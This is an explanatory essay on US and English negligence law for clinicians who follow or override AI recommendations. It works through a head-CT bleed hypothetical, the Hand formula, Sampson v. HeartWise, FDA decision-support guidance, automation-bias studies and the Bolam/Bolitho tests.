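# When following or overriding an AI recommendation counts as the human overseer's negligence

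## Negligence and the choice to follow or override

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician warnings, predictions or recommendations about a particular patient. It ranges from pop-ups about drug interactions to AI systems that read scans or propose treatments. The overseer, the person who usually makes the final decision, can follow the output (act on it) or override it (act against it or dismiss it). A patient can be injured if the clinician follows a wrong output or overrides a right one. Whether the clinician then has to pay for the injury depends mostly on negligence law. Negligence is a failure to take the reasonable care one owes another person, when that failure causes harm. In the United States, it is mainly governed by state law, which judges have developed case by case and juries apply. The law's answer can differ from the blame people actually assign, and from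 the division of responsibility that would be fair or would prevent the most harm.

In a hypothetical case, a man comes to an emergency department with a headache after a fall and has a CT scan of the head. The hospital's AI software flags a bleed, but the radiologist sees none and reports the scan as normal, and the man goes home. The AI was right. The bleed grows overnight, and he survives with a lasting disability. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports that most legal experts regard the human professional in this kind of arrangement as responsible for the final decision, because the AI only suggests a diagnosis that the radiologist confirms or rejects. But a person can be responsible for a decision without having been negligent in making it.

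### Duty, breach, causation and damage

To win, the man has to prove four things, each as more likely than not.

Duty is the easiest element of negligence to establish. Hall writes in *Adaptation of Tort Law to Modern Health Care Delivery* that clinicians owe professional care once they take on a patient's care, and that courts have often set that threshold low. Some have found a treatment relationship where a provider discussed the patient's needs only briefly, or only with a colleague. The radiologist never met the man but took on reading his scan, and few defendants in that position would dispute that they owed him a duty.

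Breach is conduct below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful practitioner would do in the same circumstances. It is hard to judge in this case because competent readers miss some faint bleeds, so a miss alone is not a breach. The man's lawyer would want to know whether the radiologist went back to the region the software marked, how long the second look took, whether the headache and the fall made a bleed likely, and whether an earlier scan or a colleague was available.

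The patient must also prove that the breach caused his disability. It did if surgeons could have prevented the disability by operating that evening. If surgery would have saved only 40 in 100 patients with such a bleed, he would more likely than not have ended up disabled anyway, and under the ordinary rule his claim fails even though the radiologist was careless. Some states relax this rule with a doctrine called lost chance, which lets a patient recover damages for the reduced odds of avoiding disability.

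Damage is the injury and its cost. If the bleed had stopped by itself and left no trace, there would be no claim, no matter how poor the reading was.

Negligence under German law also depends on duty, breach and causation. According to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), the difference is in who settles breach: an American jury weighs testimony from experts hired by the two sides, while a German court appoints its own medical expert, whose opinion is often decisive.

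### Why a bad outcome does not prove breach

Suppose a drug suits 95 of every 100 patients with some condition, and no one can tell in advance which five it won't suit. A physician who prescribes it to all 100 makes the same choice each time on the same information. If negligence depended on results, that choice would count as careful 95 times and negligent five times. Such a rule also couldn't guide physicians, because they can only base a decision on the facts available when they make it.

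Courts therefore ask what a careful practitioner would have done with the information at hand, including any AI output. The right comparison for the radiologist is a careful colleague whose screen showed a mark over one region of the brain. Colleagues who worked without the software or had already heard about the disability are poor comparisons because they would have had different information.

The rule can also count against a clinician whose patient does well. A radiologist who dismisses an AI flag without looking has been careless even if the scan turns out to be clean, and only the lack of damage keeps the matter out of court. Tacconelli and colleagues also separated carelessness from outcome in an experiment on how people judge such choices. Every participant read that the treatment had harmed the patient, which left open only whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have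 made the same decision. Whether people actually set the injury aside when they answer that is a separate empirical question.

### Custom and reasonableness

In most fields, a jury may find a defendant's conduct careless even if everyone in the trade does the same thing. The classic authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs without working radios lost their barges in a storm that weather broadcasts would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still ruled against the owners of the two tugs, reasoning that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

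According to Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, courts held physicians to the ordinary negligence rule at the start of the twentieth century but made an exception for them as the profession's standing rose, letting its customary practices set the legal standard. Courts reasoned that lay jurors cannot judge medical methods and that physicians can be trusted to put patients ahead of income. Under this standard, customary care counts as competent care, whatever the evidence behind it. In 2017 Wisconsin's highest court affirmed a decision which stated that such care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective".

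Many states have since moved to asking what a reasonable physician would have done. Peters counted twelve jurisdictions that had expressly rejected reliance on custom by 2000 and nine more that had endorsed a reasonable-physician standard, together about two in five. According to a later memorandum on jury instructions, a majority of states used reasonable-physician language or something close to it. An exact count is impossible because courts in the same state often use the language of both standards. Even where custom is formally the standard, experts seldom know what share of their colleagues would have acted as the defendant did, and trial judges let them testify about what was "acceptable" instead.

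The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes restatements of the common law that courts consult but need not follow. In May 2024, its members approved the first restatement devoted to medical malpractice, according to the institute's *Torts* (2024). Section 5 defines the standard of care as "the care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar ..." in similar circumstances. The test is therefore what peers regard as competent, which may differ from what they usually do.

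The main dispute in the drafting was over how much weight custom should keep. Under an early draft, prevailing practice presumptively set the standard. Peters, who advised the drafters and favours the change, had expected defence lawyers to complain that the new definition gave custom too little weight, but the fierce objections came from the plaintiffs' side, which thought it still gave custom far too much. The drafters removed the presumption, and the compromise comments call prevailing practices "usually" competent but allow a patient to challenge obsolete ones. The drafters also declined to write "reasonable physician" into the definition. Peters suspects they feared juries would invent their own medical norms, though he thinks that wording and the one they adopted have the same effect in court.

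The practical change is moderate. Aaron, Robertson and colleagues, in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), read the restatement as letting juries override custom in some cases and supporting the use of evidence-based guidelines, but they expect many courts to keep relying on prevailing practice for now. In a Medical Economics interview, *The new standard for medical malpractice* (2025), Aaron said that a practice everyone follows would remain very hard to call negligent, but that liability becomes more likely once a contingent of physicians thinks the practice unreasonable. Each state decides whether to adopt the new wording. The US Supreme Court cited the restatement in a March 2026 decision, summarised in the institute's *Supreme Court Cites Torts 3d* (2026), but that was a free-speech case about conversion therapy and it changed no state's malpractice law.

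English law falls between the two standards. Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would have accepted the practice. Since *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a judge may reject that opinion if it does not withstand logical analysis.

The choice of standard could decide the radiologist's case. Suppose most radiologists who use this software habitually dismiss its flags at a glance. Under a strict custom standard, that habit is a defence. Under section 5, an expert could testify that radiologists themselves regard a proper second look as the minimum, even if they skip it when busy. Custom also matters for clinicians who follow AI before most of their peers do. Peters complains that it gives too little protection to physicians who adopt defensible innovations early and too much to those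 who stay with discredited methods.

### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to define what counts as reasonable also comes from Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge left without an attendant. Under his test, a precaution is required when its burden is less than the expected harm it prevents. Expected harm is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

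In an invented example for the scan, a second look at the flagged region takes five minutes of a radiologist's time, worth $30. Among scans that the software flags and the radiologist first reads as clear, one in 200 holds a bleed that a second look would catch, and missing it costs the patient $500,000. The second look therefore prevents an expected loss of $2,500 per scan, far more than its cost, so reasonable care requires it. It would still be required if such bleeds were fifty times rarer, because the expected loss would be $50. An overnight stay with a repeat scan, at $4,000, would not be required even if it caught every one of those bleeds.

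The precaution in this example is a check. The formula does not require the radiologist to believe the software, and even a flag that is usually wrong can justify a check that takes little effort. The relevant probability is the chance that this further step would avert a harm for this kind of scan, rather than the software's overall accuracy. Jurors rarely see calculations like these, which have no formal role where custom is conclusive. They are most useful for stating what the two sides disagree about.

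### What existing law predicts

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, applied general US malpractice principles to the choice between following and overriding. They imagined an AI that recommends a chemotherapy dose for a patient with ovarian cancer, and they distinguished eight cases by whether the AI recommends standard care, whether the recommendation is right for this patient, and whether the physician follows it.

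| AI recommends | The AI is | Clinician | Care given | Patient | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Right | Follows | Standard | Does well | No liability |
| Standard care | Right | Overrides | Nonstandard | Injured | Liability |
| Standard care | Wrong | Follows | Standard | Injured | No liability |
| Standard care | Wrong | Overrides | Nonstandard | Does well | No liability |
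| Nonstandard care | Right | Follows | Nonstandard | Does well | No liability |
| Nonstandard care | Right | Overrides | Standard | Injured | No liability |
| Nonstandard care | Wrong | Follows | Nonstandard | Injured | Liability |
| Nonstandard care | Wrong | Overrides | Standard | Does well | No liability |

The patient does well in half the cells, and in those cases there is no damage and no claim. In the other four, the patient is injured, and the physician is liable in the two where the care was nonstandard but not in the two where it was standard. Once the care given and the injury are known, the AI makes no further difference, and a reader can predict the result without the first three columns.

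This is why existing law favours standard care. A physician who gives it is safe from liability whatever the software recommended, while one who departs from it bears the risk of being wrong, even if an AI supported the decision. Price and colleagues, quoted in Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, conclude that the safest way to use medical AI, as far as liability goes, is "as a confirmatory tool". They regard this as a drawback. An AI that performs better than physicians will sometimes recommend something different, such as a higher dose, and the law gives physicians a reason to refuse those recommendations. This does damage when the AI correctly recommends nonstandard care and the physician overrides it, leaving the injured patient with no claim.

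Price and colleagues expected the table to change. HealthExec quotes their view that reliance on AI will probably become a defence for physicians who depart from standard care well before courts hold anyone liable for rejecting AI advice. Lay opinion may already have shifted. In an experiment reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), potential jurors did not judge a physician more harshly for accepting nonstandard advice than for rejecting it. The restatement could also change the table, since a standard treatment that peers have come to regard as obsolete would no longer protect a physician who chose it over better advice from an AI.

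These were predictions from general principles, made when there was essentially no case law on medical AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, relays a report that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service, has since received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

The table also assumes that everyone knows what standard care is. That is often fair for a drug dose, but much less so for the brain scan, where the standard is a process of reading the images competently and following up what looks suspicious. Experts must decide whether following up includes going back to a region that the software has flagged. If it does, the radiologist who skipped that step gave substandard care and is exposed to liability. If not, the radiologist is protected.

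### What the overseer can check

A careful overseer checks what it is practical to check, and that varies a good deal between kinds of decision support.

A conventional drug alert applies a written rule. It fires when the patient's record contains two drugs that are listed as a dangerous combination. The clinician can look up the rule, see which entries triggered the alert, and confirm that the patient takes both drugs. The clinician then has to judge whether the interaction matters for this patient at this dose, and can therefore give a reason for an override that another clinician could assess.

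An image reader like the one in the scan case gives a result, perhaps with a mark on the picture or a score, but usually little explanation. The radiologist can check the output against the same image, but there is no rule to look up. When the radiologist and the software disagree, the radiologist cannot find out whether the software picked up something faint or reacted to an artefact of the scan, and has to settle the matter with a colleague's reading or a repeat scan. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2025), a systematic review, notes that this opacity also makes both causation and negligence harder to establish in court.

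Language models, which generate text to answer a question or summarise a patient's record, have nearly the opposite problem. They give reasons readily, but a fluent rationale need not reflect how the model arrived at its answer, and some of the facts in it may be invented. The clinician can check each factual statement against the chart or the literature, but this takes time. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, give the example of a preoperative summary that wrongly lists a history of cardiac arrhythmia for a patient with a healthy heart. They warn that such errors can be stated with high confidence and follow less of a pattern than human errors, so a clinician has less idea where to look. They add that regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration have not authorised general-purpose models as clinical decision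 support. A plaintiff's lawyer would ask why a surgeon who relied on that summary had not opened the patient's record, where the surgeon could have caught the error.

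## When following a wrong recommendation is negligent

Suppose one fact in the case of the man who fell were different. The software marks nothing, and the radiologist accepts that and reports the scan as normal, but the scan did show a bleed. The argument that the radiologist is at fault is that a clinician owes the patient an independent judgment, a careful check of the software's output would have found the bleed, and the man is disabled because the radiologist didn't check adequately.

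If all of that is true, following the software was negligent. A defence lawyer can contest each step, and it is often hardest to prove what a check would have found.

### The duty of independent judgment

Few people dispute that clinicians have some duty to exercise independent judgment. Hashimoto and colleagues write that the surgeon "clearly owns any decisions made while delivering care". How independent that judgment has to be is still unsettled.

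On a strict view, the clinician must reach a conclusion independently before looking at the software's output. The software is then a second reader and saves no time. On a looser view, the clinician may rely on the output unless something about the patient or the output gives reason to doubt it. Physicians already treat laboratory results this way. They don't repeat a potassium assay unless the result makes no sense for the patient.

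Relying on an AI's reading of a scan is only partly comparable to relying on a laboratory result. The physician still has to interpret a measured potassium level, but "no bleed" is already an interpretation of the scan, and interpreting the scan is the radiologist's job. The closer an output comes to the judgment the patient needs from the clinician, the weaker the case for accepting it without checking.

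Under either view, a clinician who follows a wrong recommendation is not automatically liable for the resulting injury. In Price and colleagues' table, a physician who follows a wrong recommendation to give standard care is not liable, even though the patient is injured.

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association, the largest US physicians' group, called in November 2026 for legislation to shield physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. The association points out that a plausible recommendation may rest on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and that the physician may be unable to verify those inputs. That is a good reason to excuse physicians who had no access to the inputs, but not those who could have opened the chart and didn't. A shield for everyone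 who used the product as intended might cover both groups.

### Sampson v. HeartWise

The closest American case so far is the Alabama Supreme Court's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (2023). Joshua Sampson was 29, and his family wanted to know whether they had inherited the congenital heart defect that killed his father in December 2014. His sister, a nurse, recommended a clinic in Albertville, Alabama. Its owners, family physicians William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor, used a heart-screening program licensed from HeartWise, a Texas company.

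In August 2015 the clinic's staff gave Sampson the program's full set of tests, including an electrocardiogram and a limited ultrasound of the heart's left ventricle. They sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into software that compared each result with a protocol and labelled it normal or abnormal. No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report. Saylor read the electrocardiogram himself, judged it normal, and later reviewed the report, which put the ultrasound measurements in the normal range. He testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died.

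On September 18 a nurse practitioner went through the report with Sampson and his mother and advised him to lose weight, exercise and stop using tobacco. His mother said he asked whether he was healthy and could go on with his life, and that the nurse practitioner said yes. He collapsed at home on October 5 and died the same day. A private autopsy found that he had hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital thickening of the heart muscle, which was not the condition his father had.

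His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued for wrongful death, alleging negligence and fraud. She claimed that a thorough work-up would have led doctors to implant a defibrillator, which would have saved him. In September 2022, four days before the trial date, the trial court granted summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) to every defendant. The Alabama Supreme Court reversed part of that ruling in May 2023.

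The negligence claim against the clinic and its physicians went forward on procedural grounds. They had asked for summary judgment only on the fraud claim, so the trial court should not have ruled on negligence. Two of the nine justices dissented because the widow had not raised the error in the trial court. The court did not consider whether the physicians had been careless. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, write that the case could proceed because of the allegation that the physicians should have scrutinised the software's recommendation or reached the right decision independently. The opinion does not give that reason, and it is not authority for a duty to verify.

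The ordinary negligence claim against HeartWise failed for several reasons. The licence gave the clinic "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care", which left HeartWise responsible for entering the data correctly and for having accurate protocols. The widow neither alleged nor had evidence of a mistake in either, and she had not pleaded that HeartWise designed the program negligently. Her allegations, such as misreading the tests and failing to refer her husband to a cardiologist, concerned medical care. Alabama's medical liability statute governs such claims, and she had conceded that it did not apply to HeartWise.

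However, the court revived the fraud claim against HeartWise, because a jury could find that its website had helped persuade Sampson to go to the clinic. The case then returned to the trial court, and there appears to be no later published decision.

Neither of the widow's experts testified that the software should have flagged the measurements it received. One of them, the cardiologist Joseph Salloum, said the program was built to screen people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old through it. He said expressly that he was not criticising HeartWise. Summaries of the case tend to say that the software was wrong and the doctors believed it, which oversimplifies the testimony.

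According to Salloum, the physicians made their mistake before the program produced any output. They used a screening program for a patient it did not suit, and the family took the normal result as an answer to a question about inherited disease. Comparing the report with the protocols might not have revealed the problem, but asking whom the program was meant for would have.

### What a check is worth

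The Hand formula can put a value on checking any AI system's output. Suppose a system errs in 2% of cases, a check catches half of the errors, and each uncaught error causes $500,000 in harm. For each case, the check prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × $500,000, or $5,000. Reasonable care requires the check if it costs less than $5,000 per case.

The result depends heavily on how often the check catches an error and on what the clinician has already done. The checks below are invented, and all use the same error rate and the same harm.

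| Check | Errors caught | Expected loss prevented | Cost | Worth making? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second look at the scan | 1 in 2 | $5,000 | $30 | Yes |
| Second look at an unexplained score | 1 in 1,000 | $10 | $30 | No |
| Full work-up, no earlier check | 9 in 10 | $9,000 | $6,000 | Yes |
| Full work-up after a second look | 9 in 10 of those left | About $4,500 | $6,000 | No |

The work-up is worth less after a second look because the second look has already caught half of the errors. Looking at an unexplained score takes little effort, but it is still a waste of time if it almost never reveals an error.

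The $5,000 is an upper limit. If only one uncaught error in ten injures anyone, the check is worth $500. Checking can also do harm, because a clinician who doubts the system's output will sometimes reject a correct one. If a wrong rejection does as much harm as a missed error and the system is right 98% of the time, overturning slightly more than 1% of its correct outputs cancels the whole $5,000.

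Slow checks also take time away from other patients. At $6 a minute, a 20-minute check costs only $120, but a clinician who receives 24 outputs a day would spend eight hours checking them and see no one else. The clinician usually cannot make up the lost care by working harder. The hospital can reduce the loss by hiring another reader or sending fewer cases through the system. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, notes that double-checking AI results could lower doctors' malpractice risk, but that it is unclear whether they can find the time.

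A clinician can be careless in skipping a check and still not be liable for the injury. Breach depends on the check's value across all such cases, whereas causation depends on whether it would have caught this particular error. Skipping a $30 check worth $5,000 is careless, but if the check catches exactly half of such errors and nothing else is known, the patient cannot show that it would more likely than not have prevented the injury, so the claim fails under the ordinary rule. To recover, the patient needs either evidence that this error was easier to spot than most or a state that allows recovery for a lost chance.

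### When no check would have found the error

Even if an AI system that reads brain scans is opaque, the radiologist can check its result by looking for a bleed on the same images. A risk score for complications after surgery is harder to check. The surgeon can confirm that the inputs are correct and consider whether the score is plausible, but the chart doesn't show what the right score would have been.

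A physician can reasonably rely on an opaque AI system if there is evidence of how it performs in patients like the one being treated. Medicine has never required physicians to understand how a treatment works before using it. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and this was reasonable because they had good evidence of its effects.

That evidence is often missing for particular groups. Hashimoto and colleagues describe a hypothetical tool for predicting surgical complications. Its training data came mainly from white patients, and it underestimates the risk for an African American patient. Surgeons often have no practical way to assess the training data. Mello and Guha, who studied 51 court decisions on physical injuries involving software, conclude that uneven performance across patient groups makes it hard to prove that a physician should have known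 an output was unreliable for a given patient.

Disclosure matters because it can change the result of the verification sum. Suppose the system with the 2% error rate is wrong for 11% of patients in a group that makes up a tenth of the total, and for 1% of everyone else. A clinician who knows only the average takes a second look and reasonably stops there, since the $6,000 work-up would prevent an expected loss of about $4,500. For a patient in the weak group, the same work-up would prevent an expected loss of about $25,000. Stopping after the second look is therefore careless if the clinician knows about the group, but not if they could not have known.

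If nobody knew of the weakness, the argument against the clinician fails. The patient might still have a claim against the developer for not testing the system in that group, or against the hospital for not monitoring its results. If the product's instructions or a warning to staff disclosed the weakness, the clinician could be found negligent. Sampson's age was a mismatch that the physicians could have noticed without technical knowledge, at least if they knew whom the program was for.

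Clinicians have no chance to check some AI errors. An AI triage system may misjudge how severe a case is without the attending doctor's knowledge, leaving the patient to wait. In such a case, it makes little sense to say that the doctor followed the recommendation.

### The FDA's independent-review test

US device regulation has its own test of whether a clinician can check a recommendation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision support from the definition of a medical device, and so from device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on January 29 to replace a version from three weeks earlier, explains how the agency applies the exemption.

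Software qualifies only if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines. It must support the judgment of a health professional without replacing or directing it. Its developer must intend it to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

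To meet the independent-review criterion, the FDA recommends that developers:

- state the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- identify the data it needs, and how to obtain data of adequate quality;
- describe in plain language how it works, what data it rests on and how it performed in clinical studies, including any groups of patients in which its performance is untested or highly variable;
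- show the clinician relevant facts about the individual patient, including data that were missing or unexpected.

Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet the criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time for the review. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, "time-critical" could describe many health care settings. The FDA also considers how automated the software is.

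A program that lists treatment options for kidney failure from published guidelines can pass the test if it identifies the guidelines and shows how the patient matches them. The software that reads the brain scan cannot qualify for the exemption, however well it explains its findings, because it analyses an image, so it remains a device under FDA oversight. That oversight may give a radiologist some assurance about the product in general, but it does not establish that the output is right for a particular patient.

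The guidance is nonbinding and addresses which products the agency regulates, not which clinicians are negligent. It also concerns what the developer intends clinicians to be able to do, so a program could meet every recommendation in the guidance even if a physician with 90 seconds per patient never opens the explanation.

Even so, the list is a useful guide to what a fair accusation of negligence requires. A plaintiff's lawyer can ask why a clinician ignored a warning that the program was weak for a particular group, but a clinician who never received the warning can answer that they could not have reviewed the recommendation. If HeartWise's program was for people in their fifties, saying so clearly would have warned the physicians that Sampson was outside that group.

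### Automation bias

Many clinicians who follow a wrong output did look at the evidence, but the output had influenced what they saw. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, or to miss what it does not flag. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, in which the clinician follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because nothing prompted them to. A radiologist who accepts a scan that the software left unmarked risks an error of omission.

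Trials with language models have given mixed results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from 2026, tested a voice-based system that made suggestions while physicians were still questioning the patient and forming hypotheses, and found a sign of overreliance. The timing is a plausible concern, because a physician who hears a diagnosis early may stop looking for others. The study also notes an earlier randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning on written cases, although the model did well by itself.

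The best evidence against widespread copying comes from a randomised trial in real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help with notes by those who did not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and the researchers found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, test orders or treatment plans. But the analysis covered the notes as a whole, so it cannot show what physicians do on the rare occasions when the chatbot is wrong.

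Experiments that deliberately give clinicians wrong advice answer that question more directly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably this refers to odds), while incorrect support pushed accuracy significantly below the level participants achieved without AI. According to the review, non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often, and people defer more when an output is harder to verify.

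The clearest numbers come from an older mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. To establish trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
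|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced readers gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The system was simulated, and 12 of its 40 suggestions were wrong, which is a high rate, so the percentages do not apply directly to a hospital. Michael Bernstein, a Brown University researcher who studies AI and radiologists' liability, told AJMC (2026) that his group had also seen AI mistakes lead radiologists to misread cases they had read correctly without AI.

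*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* presents evidence that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes the hope that explanations in ordinary language will help physicians understand and verify a suggested diagnosis, but a clinician who has read a persuasive explanation may feel that no further checking is needed.

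### Whether a predictable bias excuses the clinician

If most competent readers would have made the same mistake with the same output, it is hard to say that this reader fell below the standard of care. In the mammography experiment, readers at every level of experience made this mistake more than half the time.

Automation bias is a known hazard, and careful people take precautions against known hazards. Negligence law does not generally excuse a defendant for being easily distracted or too trusting. A radiologist who knows about the bias can form an opinion before opening the AI result, and a court could consider it careless to have that option and habitually open the result first. The bias is no defense for a radiologist who never opened the images.

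Often, though, the clinician does not have that option. The hospital and the developer decide whether the AI result appears before, during or after the clinician's own reading, and the hospital decides how many cases fill a shift. The verification sum can be used to estimate roughly what the order of reading is worth. Suppose that an inexperienced reader who sees the AI result first catches 20% of its errors, as in the mammography experiment, and that one who records an opinion first would catch 80%. With the 2% error rate and $500,000 harm, recording an opinion first would prevent a further $6,000 in expected losses per case. The real gain would be smaller if readers gave up their first opinion once they saw the software's, but the change could require as little as a software setting and a few more minutes per scan.

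Bernstein thinks specific workflows could probably improve radiologists' diagnostic performance, but says this needs more research. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment with mock jurors in which workflow also affected blame. Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim argue that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people see the operator as controlling the technology.

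Fault should fall on whoever could have taken the precaution. A hospital that shows the AI's answer first and allows two minutes per scan has created much of the risk, and it should not avoid responsibility by telling staff to use their own judgment. Making overseers aware of automation bias, as the EU's AI Act expects for high-risk systems, is worthwhile but cannot make up for too little time. If the hospital sets aside time for clinicians to read the scan before seeing the AI's answer and a clinician skips that step, most of the fault moves back to the clinician. Both can be negligent, for instance if the hospital set an unsafe pace and the clinician also ignored a warning that the system was unreliable for that patient.

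## When overriding a right recommendation is negligent

In the original version of the head-injury case, the software correctly marked a bleed, but the radiologist saw nothing there. The man's lawyer could try to prove that the radiologist read the scan badly, but there is a simpler argument. The software finds bleeds more accurately than the average radiologist, and the lawyer could argue that a reasonable person relies on the more accurate of two conflicting sources. On that argument, the radiologist fell below the standard of care by relying on their own reading, however long they looked at the scan.

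Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, predicted that American courts would come to accept something like this argument from statistical superiority. Once a diagnostic system is demonstrably better than physicians, they wrote, malpractice law will make its use the standard of care, and a physician who overrides it will be taking "a terrible malpractice risk". They did not welcome this, because if physicians always deferred, the outcomes in medical databases would come almost entirely from the systems' own diagnoses, and a consistent error could go unnoticed. They proposed a standard of care that requires meaningful participation by a physician.

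The prediction goes further than current doctrine. In Price and colleagues' table, a physician who overrides a right recommendation is liable only if the AI had recommended standard care, although jurors may hold physicians liable more often than the table indicates.

### Bolam, Bolitho and deference to a machine

Under English law, a doctor does not breach the duty of care merely by declining to follow an AI system that is more accurate on average, according to *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026).

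The starting point is the *Bolam* test, from a 1957 case in which a patient received electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or restraint and was severely injured by the convulsions. Doctors disagreed about whether either precaution was wise, and the defendants won because a responsible body of medical opinion supported their approach. Under this test, the radiologist's override is defensible if responsible radiologists would have dismissed a similar flag after looking at the same images.

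*Bolitho*, forty years later, concerned a failure to intubate a child. The doctor won there too, but the House of Lords said that an expert opinion is reasonable only if the experts have weighed the risks and benefits of the practice they defend. Berz cites *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999) as an example of a court applying this test. A general practitioner had not sent a man with a head injury back to hospital. A serious complication was unlikely, but it would have been so harmful, and hospital tests were so readily available, that the decision was not logically defensible.

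*Marriott* suggests how an English court might treat the radiologist. Experts who say that radiologists dismiss these flags because most are false must also explain why a small remaining chance of a bleed did not justify another look. They have a good answer if the flags cluster around a known artefact and this one had the artefact's typical appearance.

Berz would expect more of the doctor when the system has regulatory approval, suits the patient, and has been endorsed by a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance to the English health service. This applies only if the doctor can also understand, in clinical terms, why the system produced its output. A doctor who then departs from the recommendation is not automatically negligent but owes a clinically reasoned explanation. A note made at the time helps, since courts may draw inferences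 against a party that failed to keep records it had a duty to keep.

The most contestable of these conditions is that the output must be understandable. Berz argues for it on the ground that doctors cannot take responsibility for a judgment they cannot examine. Yet good evidence can justify relying on a treatment nobody fully understands, as with aspirin, and the same could apply to warnings. If a hospital's audit shows that most of the flags its radiologists dismissed were correct, the next radiologist has a strong reason to take a flag seriously, even if the software doesn't explain it. That reason may support only a duty to get a second reading, not a duty to defer.

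### What average accuracy leaves out

An accurate system can still be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm. Berz gives the example of a mammogram that detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women, in a population where 1% have cancer. Among 1,000 women, it finds nine of the ten cancers and raises about 89 false alarms, so about 91% of its positive results are wrong. A clinician facing a positive result needs to know this share, called the false discovery rate, which overall accuracy does not show.

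Comparing the system with the average clinician can also mislead. A system that outperforms most radiologists may not outperform the one accused of negligence, and developers rarely publish results that would show whether it does. Berz argues that a claimant would have to show that the system was superior for this patient and this doctor, which is seldom possible. That standard is probably too strict if it requires proof about one individual. Evidence about radiologists with similar training who read similar scans would be enough to estimate whether the system or the radiologist deserved more trust.

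Overriding a system can be reasonable when the overseer has evidence the system lacked. A radiologist may have a scan from last year with the same bright spot in the same place, which makes a fresh bleed much less likely. If the software analyzes only today's images, its accuracy across thousands of scans is not a reason to disregard the old one. Froomkin and colleagues describe a more troubling example, in which a neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia and was generally more accurate than handcrafted models. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk and suitable for treatment at home because such patients had survived well in the data. They had done so because hospitals put them straight into intensive care. A physician who knew that would have been right to override the network despite its better average results.

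*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) describes a physician who rejected an AI's recommendation to start levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, before a confirmatory test. The same study found that nine primary care physicians followed guidelines 50.5% of the time alone and 70.0% after reviewing AI recommendations, so physicians could reject some recommendations and still benefit greatly from the AI. But an overseer can find some fact the system lacks in nearly every case, and that fact supports an override only if it makes the recommendation less likely to be right or less important to act on.

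**Patients unlike the training data.** Osteogenesis imperfecta makes children's bones brittle and unusual in appearance. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025), seven radiologists tested a fracture-detection tool on children with the condition. A majority of them disagreed with the AI on 86 occasions and were right on 76. Good results in ordinary children would have been a poor guide to whether to believe the AI or the radiologists. Berz adds that requiring deference because patients do better overall could be unfair to people with rare conditions or from under-represented groups, who could be left to bear the errors.

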